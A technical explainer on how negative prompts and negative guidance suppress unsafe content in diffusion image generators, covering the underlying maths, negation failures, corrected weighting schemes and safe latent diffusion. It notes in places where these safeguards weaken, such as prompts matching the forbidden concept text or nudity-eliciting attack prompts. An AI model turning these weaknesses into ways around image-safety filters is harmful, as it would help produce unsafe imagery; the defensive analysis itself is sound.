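# Negative prompts and negative guidance for suppressing unsafe content in image generators

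## How an image generator follows a prompt and how a negative prompt enters

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many generators also accept a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. People mostly enter terms like "blurry" or "bad anatomy" to get better-looking images. A developer can also use the negative prompt as a safety measure by putting "nudity" or "violence" in it and leaving it on for every user. Both uses rely on diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the software can compute what the unwanted concept would contribute and subtract it. This is called negative guidance, or safety guidance when a provider or developer sets it up against unsafe content.

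Developers have other safeguards too. They can filter the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with sexual images. They can also change a finished model's parameters until it stops producing a concept, which is called weight editing, concept erasure or unlearning. According to Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, the hard part is removing the concept without harming everything else. Developers can also screen prompts, or run a classifier over finished images and withhold some of them. Screening prompts for bad words catches little. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate images (the I2P set), and a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic. Negative guidance acts while the image is forming, after a prompt filter and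 before an output classifier, and it needs no retraining. However, the model must have learned the concept, since otherwise there is nothing to subtract. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data, although in their test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, filtering and guidance together did better than either alone.

### From noise to a picture

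To train a diffusion model, engineers take an image $x_0$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, and train a neural network to work out from the mixture which noise they added:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0, so $x_t$ goes from a nearly clean image to pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and training minimizes the squared error of that prediction.

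Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from static, gets a noise prediction, removes part of that noise, and repeats. It takes many steps because a single prediction isn't accurate enough to turn static into a finished image. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library for running Stable Diffusion, gives a default of 50 steps. Rearranging the formula above also gives an estimate of the finished image at any step. Early estimates are blurry with a rough layout, and detail appears in the later steps.

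Stable Diffusion runs every denoising step on a compressed version of the image, which takes far less computation than working on the pixels directly. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and a decoder network turns such a grid back into pixels in one pass. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each.

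A text encoder, which is a neural network, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network compare each position in the latent image with each word's vector and mix in information from the words that fit best. So "moustache" mostly affects the region where a face is taking shape.

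The network takes text as an input, and that text doesn't have to be the user's prompt. From the same noisy image, the network can produce a noise prediction for the prompt, $\epsilon(p)$, for some other text $n$, $\epsilon(n)$, or for an empty string, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$. The steps that follow all use arithmetic to combine these predictions.

### What the noise prediction means

The arithmetic makes sense because a noise prediction is also a direction. For an ideally trained network, as *CFG-OEC* (2025) sets out,

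$$\epsilon(x_t \mid y) = -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the text and $p_t(x_t \mid y)$ is the probability of the noisy image $x_t$ given that text. The gradient on the right is the score. It points toward noisy images that are more probable for this text. The noise prediction points the opposite way, and since the sampler subtracts it, each step moves the image toward what is probable.

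Real networks only approximate this. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function, so statements about which distribution a formula samples from hold for the ideal case.

Many newer models predict something else, often a "velocity" that combines noise and clean image. With a fixed noise schedule, simple transformations convert noise, velocity, clean-image and score predictions into one another, as *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. The weights in the guidance formulas below also add up to one, so the formulas keep the same form whichever quantity a model predicts.

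### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that simply uses $\epsilon(p)$ at every step tends to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans. During training they blank out the condition (in text-to-image models, the caption) at random for some of the examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling they compute both predictions and exaggerate the difference:

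$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives $\epsilon(p)$. Above 1 the result goes past $\epsilon(p)$, and images fit the prompt more closely but vary less. The default in Hugging Face's software is 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(p) - w\,\epsilon(\varnothing)$, which is equivalent with $s = 1 + w$. Comparing guidance strengths across papers requires checking which convention each one uses, because $w = 6.5$ is the same as $s = 7.5$.

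The difference between the two noise predictions, $\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$, is a useful direction because it works as a classifier without separate training. By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid \text{prompt})/p(x)$ is proportional to the probability that an image $x$ belongs to the prompt. The difference is, up to a negative factor, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. Moving the image along this gradient makes it look more like the prompt and less like images in general.

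### Two ways to add a negative prompt

The common way takes no new machinery. The software puts the negative text where the empty string was:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(n) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n)\big) = s\,\epsilon(p) - (s-1)\,\epsilon(n)$$

At $s = 7.5$, the prompt's prediction has a weight of 7.5 and the negative prompt's has a weight of −6.5. At $s = 1$, the negative weight is zero, so the software ignores the negative prompt when guidance is off, as noted in Hugging Face's documentation. Each step still requires two predictions when a negative prompt is used with guidance. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the formula in the $1+w$ notation in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* and study it in Stable Diffusion 2.

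The other way keeps the empty prompt and subtracts a separate term with a weight $g$ of its own:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) - g\,\big(\epsilon(n) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

Safe latent diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, is an elaborate version of this. (They put the subtracted term inside the bracket that $s$ multiplies, so the effective $g$ is $s$ times their own weight.)

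The first formula, which replaces the empty prompt with the negative prompt, is a special case of the second. Setting $g = s - 1$ in the second formula cancels the empty-prompt terms and leaves the first, so in the first form the negative weight is fixed at $s - 1$. Suppose that for one number in the latent image the empty prompt gives 0.10, the prompt 0.20 and the negative prompt 0.15. Plain guidance at $s = 7.5$ gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. The first form gives 0.15 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the second, with $g = 6.5$, also gives 0.85 − 6.5 × 0.05 = 0.525.

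The separate term has several advantages for safety work. A developer can make it weaker or stronger without changing how closely images follow the prompt, switch it off for some steps, and apply it to only some parts of the latent image. It also leaves the negative-prompt field free for users. Schramowski and colleagues object to the replacement form partly because it takes this useful tool away from them. However, the separate term requires a third prediction at every step, which adds about 50% more computation.

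Negative prompts are less effective when the user's prompt is close to the forbidden text. If the two are identical, then $\epsilon(p) = \epsilon(n)$, and the replacement form gives $s\,\epsilon(n) - (s-1)\,\epsilon(n) = \epsilon(n)$, the ordinary unguided prediction for the forbidden concept. The negative prompt only cancels the exaggeration that guidance would have added. With a separate term, the net push points away from the concept only if $g$ is larger than $s$. Real prompts rarely match a safety list word for word, but the closer the match, the more this matters.

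### Why "without a moustache" tends to fail

Writing an exclusion into the prompt itself is simpler than using a negative prompt, but it often fails. Koulischer and colleagues report that when Stable Diffusion is given "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", it almost always draws the moustache. They attribute this to its text encoder, CLIP, which handles negation badly. This is plausibly because CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures. Recognising which things a caption mentions is nearly always enough for that task, and "without a moustache" mentions a moustache.

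A negative prompt avoids the problem because the encoder only has to represent "a moustache", which it does well, and the minus sign in the formula supplies the negation.

A better encoder improves results on some tests, as expected if the encoder is at fault. *Know "No" Better* (2025) describes NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on negated captions. Changing only the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to NegationCLIP raised the score on negated prompts from 0.295 to 0.449 without harming general prompt-following. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports a similar gain for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with another retrained encoder, from 32.60% to 45.65% accuracy on prompts that pair a wanted object with an unwanted one, though more than half of the images still failed. SDXL, the larger successor to 1.5, scored only 27.45% with its original encoders.

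NegationCLIP brings almost no gain on a harder test, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026). The test negates attributes and relations but requires every named object to appear, so an image for "a non-wooden bench" must still show a bench. On prompts with one negated statement, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 44.1% right with its own encoder and 44.3% with NegationCLIP, though the comparison is loose because the two runs used different guidance scales. Elfatairy and colleagues still seem right that representing "not red" differently from "red" in the encoder helps only if the rest of the generator can use the difference.

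Newer generators have moved away from CLIP. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image take their text vectors from large language models, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds a language model's encoder to two CLIP encoders. This has not cured the problem. Of the eleven model configurations that Elfatairy and colleagues tested, nine did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement:

| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
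|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Accuracy fell most for colour, from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". A model that ignores "not" will still satisfy some negated statements by luck, so all the figures for negated statements probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. The last row of the table doesn't show that the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 handles negation well, because a model that is poor at positive statements will satisfy more negated ones by luck.

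Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion with a different method in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They generate one image from a prompt that includes a concept and another from a prompt that negates it, then subtract the second image's score for the concept's presence from the first's. A perfect generator would in principle score 1, but the practical ceiling is nearer 0.64, roughly the average score the automatic scorers gave when the concept was supposed to be present. FLUX.2-klein-9B, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo all scored below 0.04. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09, and Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models. People who checked a sample of images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 saw the negated concept in 87.3% of those that should have lacked it.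 Naming an opposite ("dirty" for "clean") worked better than using "no" or "not".

Two of the closed models did better than the open ones, but none of the six followed negation reliably. All of these prompts were harmless, and there is no reason to assume that "no nudity" works better than "no streetlights".

### How researchers measure suppression and its side effects

Papers on safety guidance ask how often the unsafe concept still appears, and how much damage the guidance does to everything else.

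Most studies measure unsafe content with automatic detectors. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and researchers choose which ones count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia; counting breasts or buttocks as well would give higher rates for the same images. Q16, a broader classifier built on CLIP, also flags violence, gore and other disturbing content, and it tends to flag too much. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that the two detectors combined have a false-positive rate of roughly 9%, about the same as the share of images flagged under their strongest setting. A further drop below about that level is therefore little evidence that the images are safer.

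When attackers write prompts to defeat the safeguard, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of those prompts that still produce an image the detector marks as unsafe. The detector's errors affect this rate. The rate also depends on how many images the attacker can generate per prompt, since a prompt that fails once may succeed on the tenth try.

For side effects, researchers need prompts with nothing unsafe in them. The standard choice is captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with descriptions written by people. They generate images from the captions, often 30,000 of them, and compute the FID, a distance between two sets of images. It runs both sets through an image-recognition network, summarises each set's features by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and compares them:

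$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means the generated images are more like the reference set. FID gives some indication of realism when the reference set is real photographs, but it measures how much the guidance changed the output when the reference set is the same model's images without guidance. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable.

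The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text by the similarity of their CLIP vectors. Higher is better, though some papers, including Schramowski and colleagues', report a distance, where lower is better. The score is a reasonable check that images from harmless prompts still show what the user wanted, but a bad way to tell whether a concept has been removed. When Gautam and colleagues scored their image pairs with CLIP alone, the open models' results were at most 0.0036, practically zero. Scoring the same kind of pairs with a model that answers questions about images gave average differences of 0.09 to 0.16.

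## What subtracting a concept does to the distribution of images

Negative guidance works on single denoising steps, but a provider cares about which images come out at the end and how often. For a given prompt, a generator defines a probability distribution over images, in which some images are likely and most are practically impossible. Subtracting a concept at every step changes this distribution. With a constant weight, the new distribution is rather different from the old one with the unwanted images removed.

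### Negation as division

The idea comes from energy-based models, in which a network gives each image $x$ a number $E(x)$, its energy, and the image's probability is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, trained one such model per concept, so that low energy means that the image shows the concept. Adding two energies multiplies the probabilities and favours images that show both concepts. To negate a concept $c_1$, they flipped the sign of its energy, which divides by its probability:

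$$p(x \mid \text{not } c_1, c_2) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x \mid c_1)^{\alpha}} \propto e^{\alpha E(x \mid c_1) - E(x \mid c_2)}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of the negation, and they used only 0.01.

The second concept, $c_2$, is needed because "not $c_1$" doesn't define a distribution alone. Nearly every possible grid of pixels lacks a red cube, and nearly all of those grids are random noise. The quantity $1/p(x \mid c_1)$ is largest for the images least like the concept, and its total over all images is infinite, so it can't be scaled into a probability distribution. In practice, sampling with only the negated concept produced "chaotic textures". Pairing it with a positive concept keeps the results among realistic images.

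Negating a colour suppressed it only partially. In simple rendered scenes, a model that controlled only an object's position produced a given colour 20.1% of the time. Negating that colour cut the figure to 9.6%, but position accuracy fell from 98.4% to 87.2%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, carried the operation over to diffusion models. They start from

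$$p(x \mid \text{not } n, c) \propto p(x)\,\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(n \mid x)} \propto p(x)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid n)}$$

where $c$ is the wanted concept and $n$ the unwanted one. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction of scores, so in terms of noise predictions the sampler can use

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(n)\big)$$

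This is the formula from the previous section that has a separate negative term, with both weights set to $w$. Like their predecessors, Liu and colleagues pair the two concepts because the negation of "dark" could be "bright", but it could also be random noise.

"Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models" tested its negation operator on faces with three either-or attributes (smiling, glasses and gender), where "not" has a clear meaning. When three attributes were combined, 68.9% of the images from its diffusion model had all three right, against 30.0% for the energy-based method. The paper left negation out of its tests on object positions because "not at this spot" doesn't specify where the object should go.

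### Where a constant weight pushes hardest

The subtracted term is easier to understand without a prompt, so take the empty-prompt prediction and subtract the concept with a constant weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) - \lambda\,\big(\epsilon(n) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

By Bayes' rule, as Koulischer and colleagues point out, this implies the distribution

$$\tilde p(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(n \mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

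Here $p(n \mid x)$ is the posterior probability that image $x$ shows the concept. For a harmless image it should be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous result. The formula therefore lowers the probability of unsafe images but also greatly raises the probability of images that are extremely unlike them, whether or not anyone wants those images. If the posterior falls toward zero fast enough, the total over all images is infinite, so the formula doesn't define a distribution to sample from.

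A one-dimensional example shows this in full. Suppose an "image" is a single number, and the data come in equal parts from two Gaussians (bell curves) with variance 1. The allowed one is centred at −2 and the forbidden one at +2. The posterior of the forbidden Gaussian is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x}}$$

The score of the whole mixture is $-x + 4p - 2$, and the score of the forbidden Gaussian is $-x + 2$. The second exceeds the first by $4(1-p)$, so constant guidance subtracts $4\lambda(1-p)$ from the score, which pushes samples to the left. The last column of this table gives that push multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, a correction derived below.

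| Position $x$ | Posterior $p$ | Constant push, $4(1-p)$ | Corrected push, $4p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (allowed centre) | 0.0003 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| +1 | 0.982 | 0.07 | 3.93 |
| +2 (forbidden centre) | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The constant push has the right direction and the wrong size. It acts at full strength on samples that are already where they should be, and hardly at all on a sample in the middle of the forbidden Gaussian. With $\lambda = 1$ the implied distribution can be worked out exactly. Writing $N(x; m)$ for a Gaussian of variance 1 centred at $m$,

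$$\tilde p(x) \propto N(x; 2) + 2\,N(x; -2) + e^{16}\,N(x; -6)$$

Since $e^{16}$ is about 8.9 million, almost all the probability moves to around −6, where there are no data. The total is finite here only because the two Gaussians are equally wide. If the forbidden Gaussian had half the variance, the total would already be infinite at $\lambda = 1$.

A real sampler doesn't quite reach this distribution either. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains that at every noise level, the sampler needs the score of the target distribution after that much noise has blurred it. Adding or subtracting the scores of separately blurred distributions gives this score only at zero noise. The paper derives this for products, and it also applies to division, which is a product with a negative exponent. The proposed remedy is to take several corrective steps at each noise level, which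 requires more computation.

In the two-Gaussian example the discrepancy is large. At $\lambda = 1$, a deterministic sampler taking very small steps leaves nearly a fifth of its samples on the forbidden side of zero, compared with half without guidance. Most of the others are displaced, ending up between −3 and −7. At high noise the two Gaussians overlap and the push is moderate everywhere, so a sample that starts far enough to the right soon reaches the region where the push fades, and it stays on the forbidden side.

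Adding a positive prompt makes the distribution well-behaved but does not stop the overshoot. Suppose the prompt describes exactly the allowed Gaussian, and the forbidden text replaces the empty prompt, as it does in most software. At guidance scale $s$, the implied distribution is $N(x;-2)^s / N(x;2)^{s-1}$, which is a Gaussian centred at $2 - 4s$. The centre is −6 at $s = 2$ and −28 at the common default of 7.5. With an ordinary empty prompt, the centre stays at about −2 even at 7.5.

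Smaller exponents on the negated distribution are much safer. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* uses 0.5. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a toy test with an exponent of 0.35, in which 4,973 of 5,000 samples landed near an allowed centre and none near a forbidden one. By comparison, the negative prompt's exponent is 0.87 times the prompt's at the default guidance scale.

### The weight that removes only the concept

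Removing a concept ought to mean keeping each image in proportion to the probability that it lacks the concept:

$$p(x \mid \text{not } n) \propto p(x)\,\big(1 - p(n \mid x)\big)$$

This always has a finite total, because the factor in brackets never exceeds one. Koulischer and colleagues derive the guidance rule that goes with it. The score of the right-hand side is the score of $p(x)$ plus the gradient of $\log(1 - p(n \mid x))$, and by the chain rule

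$$\nabla \log\big(1 - p(n \mid x)\big) = -\frac{\nabla p(n \mid x)}{1 - p(n \mid x)} = -\frac{p(n \mid x)}{1 - p(n \mid x)}\,\nabla \log p(n \mid x)$$

The last gradient is the difference between the concept's score and the unconditional score, which is what ordinary negative guidance subtracts. In terms of noise predictions,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) - \frac{p(n \mid x)}{1 - p(n \mid x)}\,\big(\epsilon(n) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

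Constant guidance is therefore missing only one factor, the posterior odds that the image shows the concept. When the concept is absent, these odds are near zero and the guidance nearly vanishes. The factor is 1 at even odds and grows without limit as the concept becomes certain.

In the two-Gaussian example, multiplying $4(1-p)$ by $p/(1-p)$ leaves $4p$. Subtracting that from the mixture's score gives

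$$(-x + 4p - 2) - 4p = -(x + 2)$$

which is exactly the score of the allowed Gaussian. This also avoids the sampling problem that *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* identifies. Blurring a mixture is the same as blurring its parts and mixing them afterwards, so the identity holds at every noise level, provided that the posterior is the one for the noisy image. When Koulischer and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test with the exact posterior, guiding away from one Gaussian gave the same result as guiding toward the others, while a constant weight failed completely. They also allow an extra multiplier $\lambda_0$ in front of the odds, but the match is exact only at $\lambda_0 = 1$.

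Other researchers have derived the same quantity in different ways. Safe Denoiser, a 2025 method, treats the training data as split into a safe and an unsafe set and recovers the prediction for the safe set alone. According to *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), its weight is the ratio of the unsafe to the safe density at the current noise level, with each density scaled by its set's total, which is again the posterior odds. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) gives exact rules for negation and "or" that use posterior probabilities only as multipliers and take all the gradients from the diffusion model. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) replaces negation with a related operation called contrast, because a sampler can draw from it directly. A diffusion model doesn't output a posterior, so for any rule that needs one, the sampler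 has to estimate it as the image forms.

Koulischer and colleagues write that the failure of constant weights in one dimension need not imply failure in high-dimensional spaces, and that negative prompting has proved to be a valuable tool. Their examples use a few well-separated Gaussians, whereas the posterior varies in a far more complicated way among natural images. A picture can also change in many ways that have nothing to do with the concept, so moving away from nudity needn't take it outside the distribution of natural images the way moving left of −2 leaves the distribution in the one-dimensional example.

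Small experiments with Stable Diffusion 2 do show some sign of the predicted side effect. When the prompt "English breakfast" was paired with an unrelated negative prompt about the view of a skyline, ordinary negative prompting still altered the image, including a tea cup, although the picture continued to match the prompt. The example seems useful for identifying where constant guidance is unnecessary, but not for estimating how much damage it does.

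### When the negative prompt overlaps with the prompt

Even with a well-chosen weight, subtracting a concept may also remove things that the user wants. Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, but real prompts often share content. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2023) shows Stable Diffusion images in which an armchair, sunglasses, a crown or a horse disappears because the negative prompt mentions it along with the unwanted detail.

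Their method, Perp-Neg, treats the two influences as arrows. Let $d_p = \epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$ be the direction of the prompt and $d_n = \epsilon(n) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$ that of the negative prompt. Perp-Neg splits $d_n$ into a part along $d_p$ and a part at right angles to it, and subtracts only the second:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w_p\,d_p - w_n\left(d_n - \frac{\langle d_p, d_n\rangle}{\lVert d_p\rVert^2}\,d_p\right)$$

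The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much the two arrows point the same way. Suppose $d_p = (2, 0)$, $d_n = (1, 1)$ and both weights are 1. Plain subtraction gives $(1, -1)$, which halves the prompt's strength. Perp-Neg gives $(2, -1)$, which keeps the prompt's full strength. If the two texts are identical, the perpendicular part is zero and the prompt keeps its full effect.

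Armandpour and colleagues measured the benefit on camera angles because Stable Diffusion tends to draw animals from the front regardless of the prompt. They requested side and back views of a panda, a lion and a peacock, and put the other views in the negative prompt ("a panda, front view"). They then counted the realistic images that showed the requested view, using 50 random seeds per text prompt.

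| Method, on Stable Diffusion | Side view | Back view |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 42.0% | 14.6% |
| Plain negation | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Perp-Neg | 73.1% | 40.4% |

Plain negation gave worse results than using no negative prompt. The prompt and the negative prompt both contained "panda", so subtracting the negative prompt also removed much of the panda and left artefacts or an empty scene.

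This helps users who write their own negative prompts, but it is a problem for safety because Perp-Neg preserves whatever the prompt asks for. If someone requests a nude figure and the provider's negative prompt is "nudity", much of the negative direction probably lies along the prompt's, and Perp-Neg removes that part. The protection would then be weakest against the most explicit requests. Perp-Neg is more useful when unsafe content appears without the user having asked for it. It also does not correct the weight, so the perpendicular part still acts on images in which the concept is absent.

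### Subtracting probabilities instead of dividing by them

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, change the target itself. Rectified flow is the approach behind Stable Diffusion 3.5, among others. The network predicts a velocity that carries noise toward an image, having learned from straight-line mixtures of the two. Liao and colleagues take a distribution $\pi^+$ to promote and a distribution $\pi^-$ to avoid, and subtract one from the other:

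$$\pi^{\text{sign}}(x) = (1+\alpha)\,\pi^+(x) - \alpha\,\pi^-(x)$$

The total is 1, but the value can be negative in places, so this isn't an ordinary probability distribution. Extending the usual velocity formula to it nevertheless gives a usable guidance rule:

$$v = v^+ + \frac{\alpha r}{(1+\alpha) - \alpha r}\,(v^+ - v^-), \qquad r = \frac{\pi^-(x)}{\pi^+(x)}$$

The densities and velocities are those at the current noise level. Where the unwanted distribution has negligible density, $r$ and the weight are both near zero. As a sample approaches the boundary where $\pi^{\text{sign}}$ reaches zero, the weight grows without limit, so the boundary acts as a barrier.

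Liao and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, no samples enter the region where $\pi^{\text{sign}}$ is negative, and that images appear with exactly the density $\pi^{\text{sign}}$ in the part of the positive region that the sampler reaches. The two regions are separated by a buffer where $\pi^{\text{sign}}$ is positive but no samples arrive. The buffer must exist for the probabilities to add up, because its positive mass exactly balances the negative mass.

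The two-Gaussian example shows how the buffer can exclude allowed samples. Let $\pi^+$ be the whole mixture and $\pi^-$ the forbidden Gaussian. At $\alpha = 1$ the signed target is the allowed Gaussian, and the weight reduces to the posterior odds $p/(1-p)$. At $\alpha = 2$ the target turns negative to the right of about 0.27, but the sampler already stops at about −1.57, which also removes the third of the allowed Gaussian nearest to the forbidden one. Too large an $\alpha$ therefore excludes unsafe images firmly but also removes harmless images that resemble them, such as, presumably, swimwear or classical sculpture when the concept is nudity.

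The method also helps when training on clean data alone is not enough. Liao and colleagues trained a maze planner only on routes that never hit a wall, but the planner still produced routes through walls because nothing in the data marked them as forbidden. Adding the wall interiors as $\pi^-$ removed the crossings and kept the routes varied. Constant guidance either left some crossings or, at higher strength, made the routes nearly alike.

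The image experiment tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts written to elicit nudity. The attack success rate fell from 15.19% to 6.33%, with similar image quality and prompt-following on harmless captions. The comparison is reasonably fair, since every method started from the same model, already fine-tuned toward safe outputs. But the set-up required training two small add-on networks, one for safe images and one for unsafe ones. The remaining 6.33% doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only exact densities and continuous motion. In practice, the sampler takes finite steps, relies on an estimate of $r$, and needs a minimum value for the denominator to keep the weight from growing without bound.

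## Safe latent diffusion, step by step

The right amount to subtract depends on how likely it is that the forming image shows the concept. Safe latent diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues released in November 2022, uses a substitute for this probability that takes much less computation. At every step, it compares the noise prediction for the user's prompt with the one for the unsafe concept, one number at a time, and subtracts the concept only where the difference is below a threshold. Later papers on safety guidance often use it as a baseline.

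### The safety term

The unsafe concept $n$ is a text, by default a list of twenty terms running from "hate" to "cruelty". At each step the sampler combines three noise predictions, for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the concept:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing) - \gamma\big)$$

Leaving momentum aside for now, the safety term $\gamma$ is

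$$\gamma = \mu \odot \big(\epsilon(n) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. So $\mu$ isn't a single weight. It has one entry for each number in the latent image, which makes 16,384 entries for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Writing $d = \epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n)$ for the difference at one of those numbers, the entry is

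$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ determines where the guidance applies, so the threshold condition acts as a mask over the latent image. The safety scale $s_S$ sets how quickly the factor $\mu$ rises to its maximum of 1. Schramowski and colleagues intend $\mu$ to select the parts of the prompt's prediction that would lead toward the unsafe concept.

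Their paper prints $\max(1, |\phi|)$, with $\phi = s_S\,d$, in both the equation and the pseudo-code, but this is a mistake for $\min(1, |\phi|)$. As printed, the factor is never below 1 and has no upper limit. Yet they explain in the surrounding text that they clip the factor to avoid artefacts, and that a larger safety scale just sets more of the values to 1. Both statements are true only of the minimum. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the pipeline in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, confirms this by capping the factor at 1.0. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, also write the formula with a minimum.

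The paper's Medium setting has a safety scale of 1000 and a threshold of 0.01. The table below applies it to three made-up latent elements at $s = 7.5$, without momentum.

| Element | Empty prompt | Prompt | Concept | $d$ | Factor | Result without safety term | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
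| C | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.52 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

For element A, the difference of −0.02 is below the threshold, so the mask is on. The scaled difference is 1000 × 0.02 = 20, which the software clips to 1. The safety term is then 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, and the result is 0.48 + 7.5 × (0.02 − 0.04) = 0.33. With the printed maximum, the factor would stay at 20 and the result would be −5.37, far outside the normal range of a noise prediction, since the noise rarely goes beyond ±3. For element B, the prompt's and concept's values are swapped, so the difference is above the threshold, the mask is off, and nothing changes.

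### What the mask selects

Element C is element A with every sign reversed. In both, the prompt moves the value halfway from the empty prompt's prediction to the concept's. The method corrects A but not C because the mask depends on the sign of the difference. It also doesn't correct element B, where the prompt moves the value further in the concept's direction than the concept itself does.

It is hard to see a good reason for this. A positive entry in a noise prediction isn't less safe than a negative one, so the mask seems rather arbitrary and only loosely connected to whether the prompt is steering the image toward the concept. If the differences are spread evenly around zero, a threshold of 0 switches the guidance on for half of the latent image, and any higher threshold switches it on for more.

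Yu and Moon, who propose a rival method, plotted the mask and similarly found that as the settings get stronger, the guidance spreads over the whole picture instead of concentrating on the unsafe region. In some of their examples, the strongest setting produced a very different image that was just as unsafe as the original.

They also object that the factor grows with the distance between the two predictions, so it is larger where the prompt and the concept disagree. This is true, but clipping makes it less important. Under Medium the factor reaches 1 once the difference reaches 0.001, while the entries of a noise prediction are typically around 1 in size, so for most elements the factor is probably either 0 or 1. The dependence on distance matters most clearly when the prompt is identical to the concept text. The factor is then zero everywhere and the sampler follows the forbidden text with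 full guidance, whereas a plain negative prompt would at least have cancelled the amplification that guidance adds.

When the factor is 1 everywhere, the whole method reduces to

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n)\big)$$

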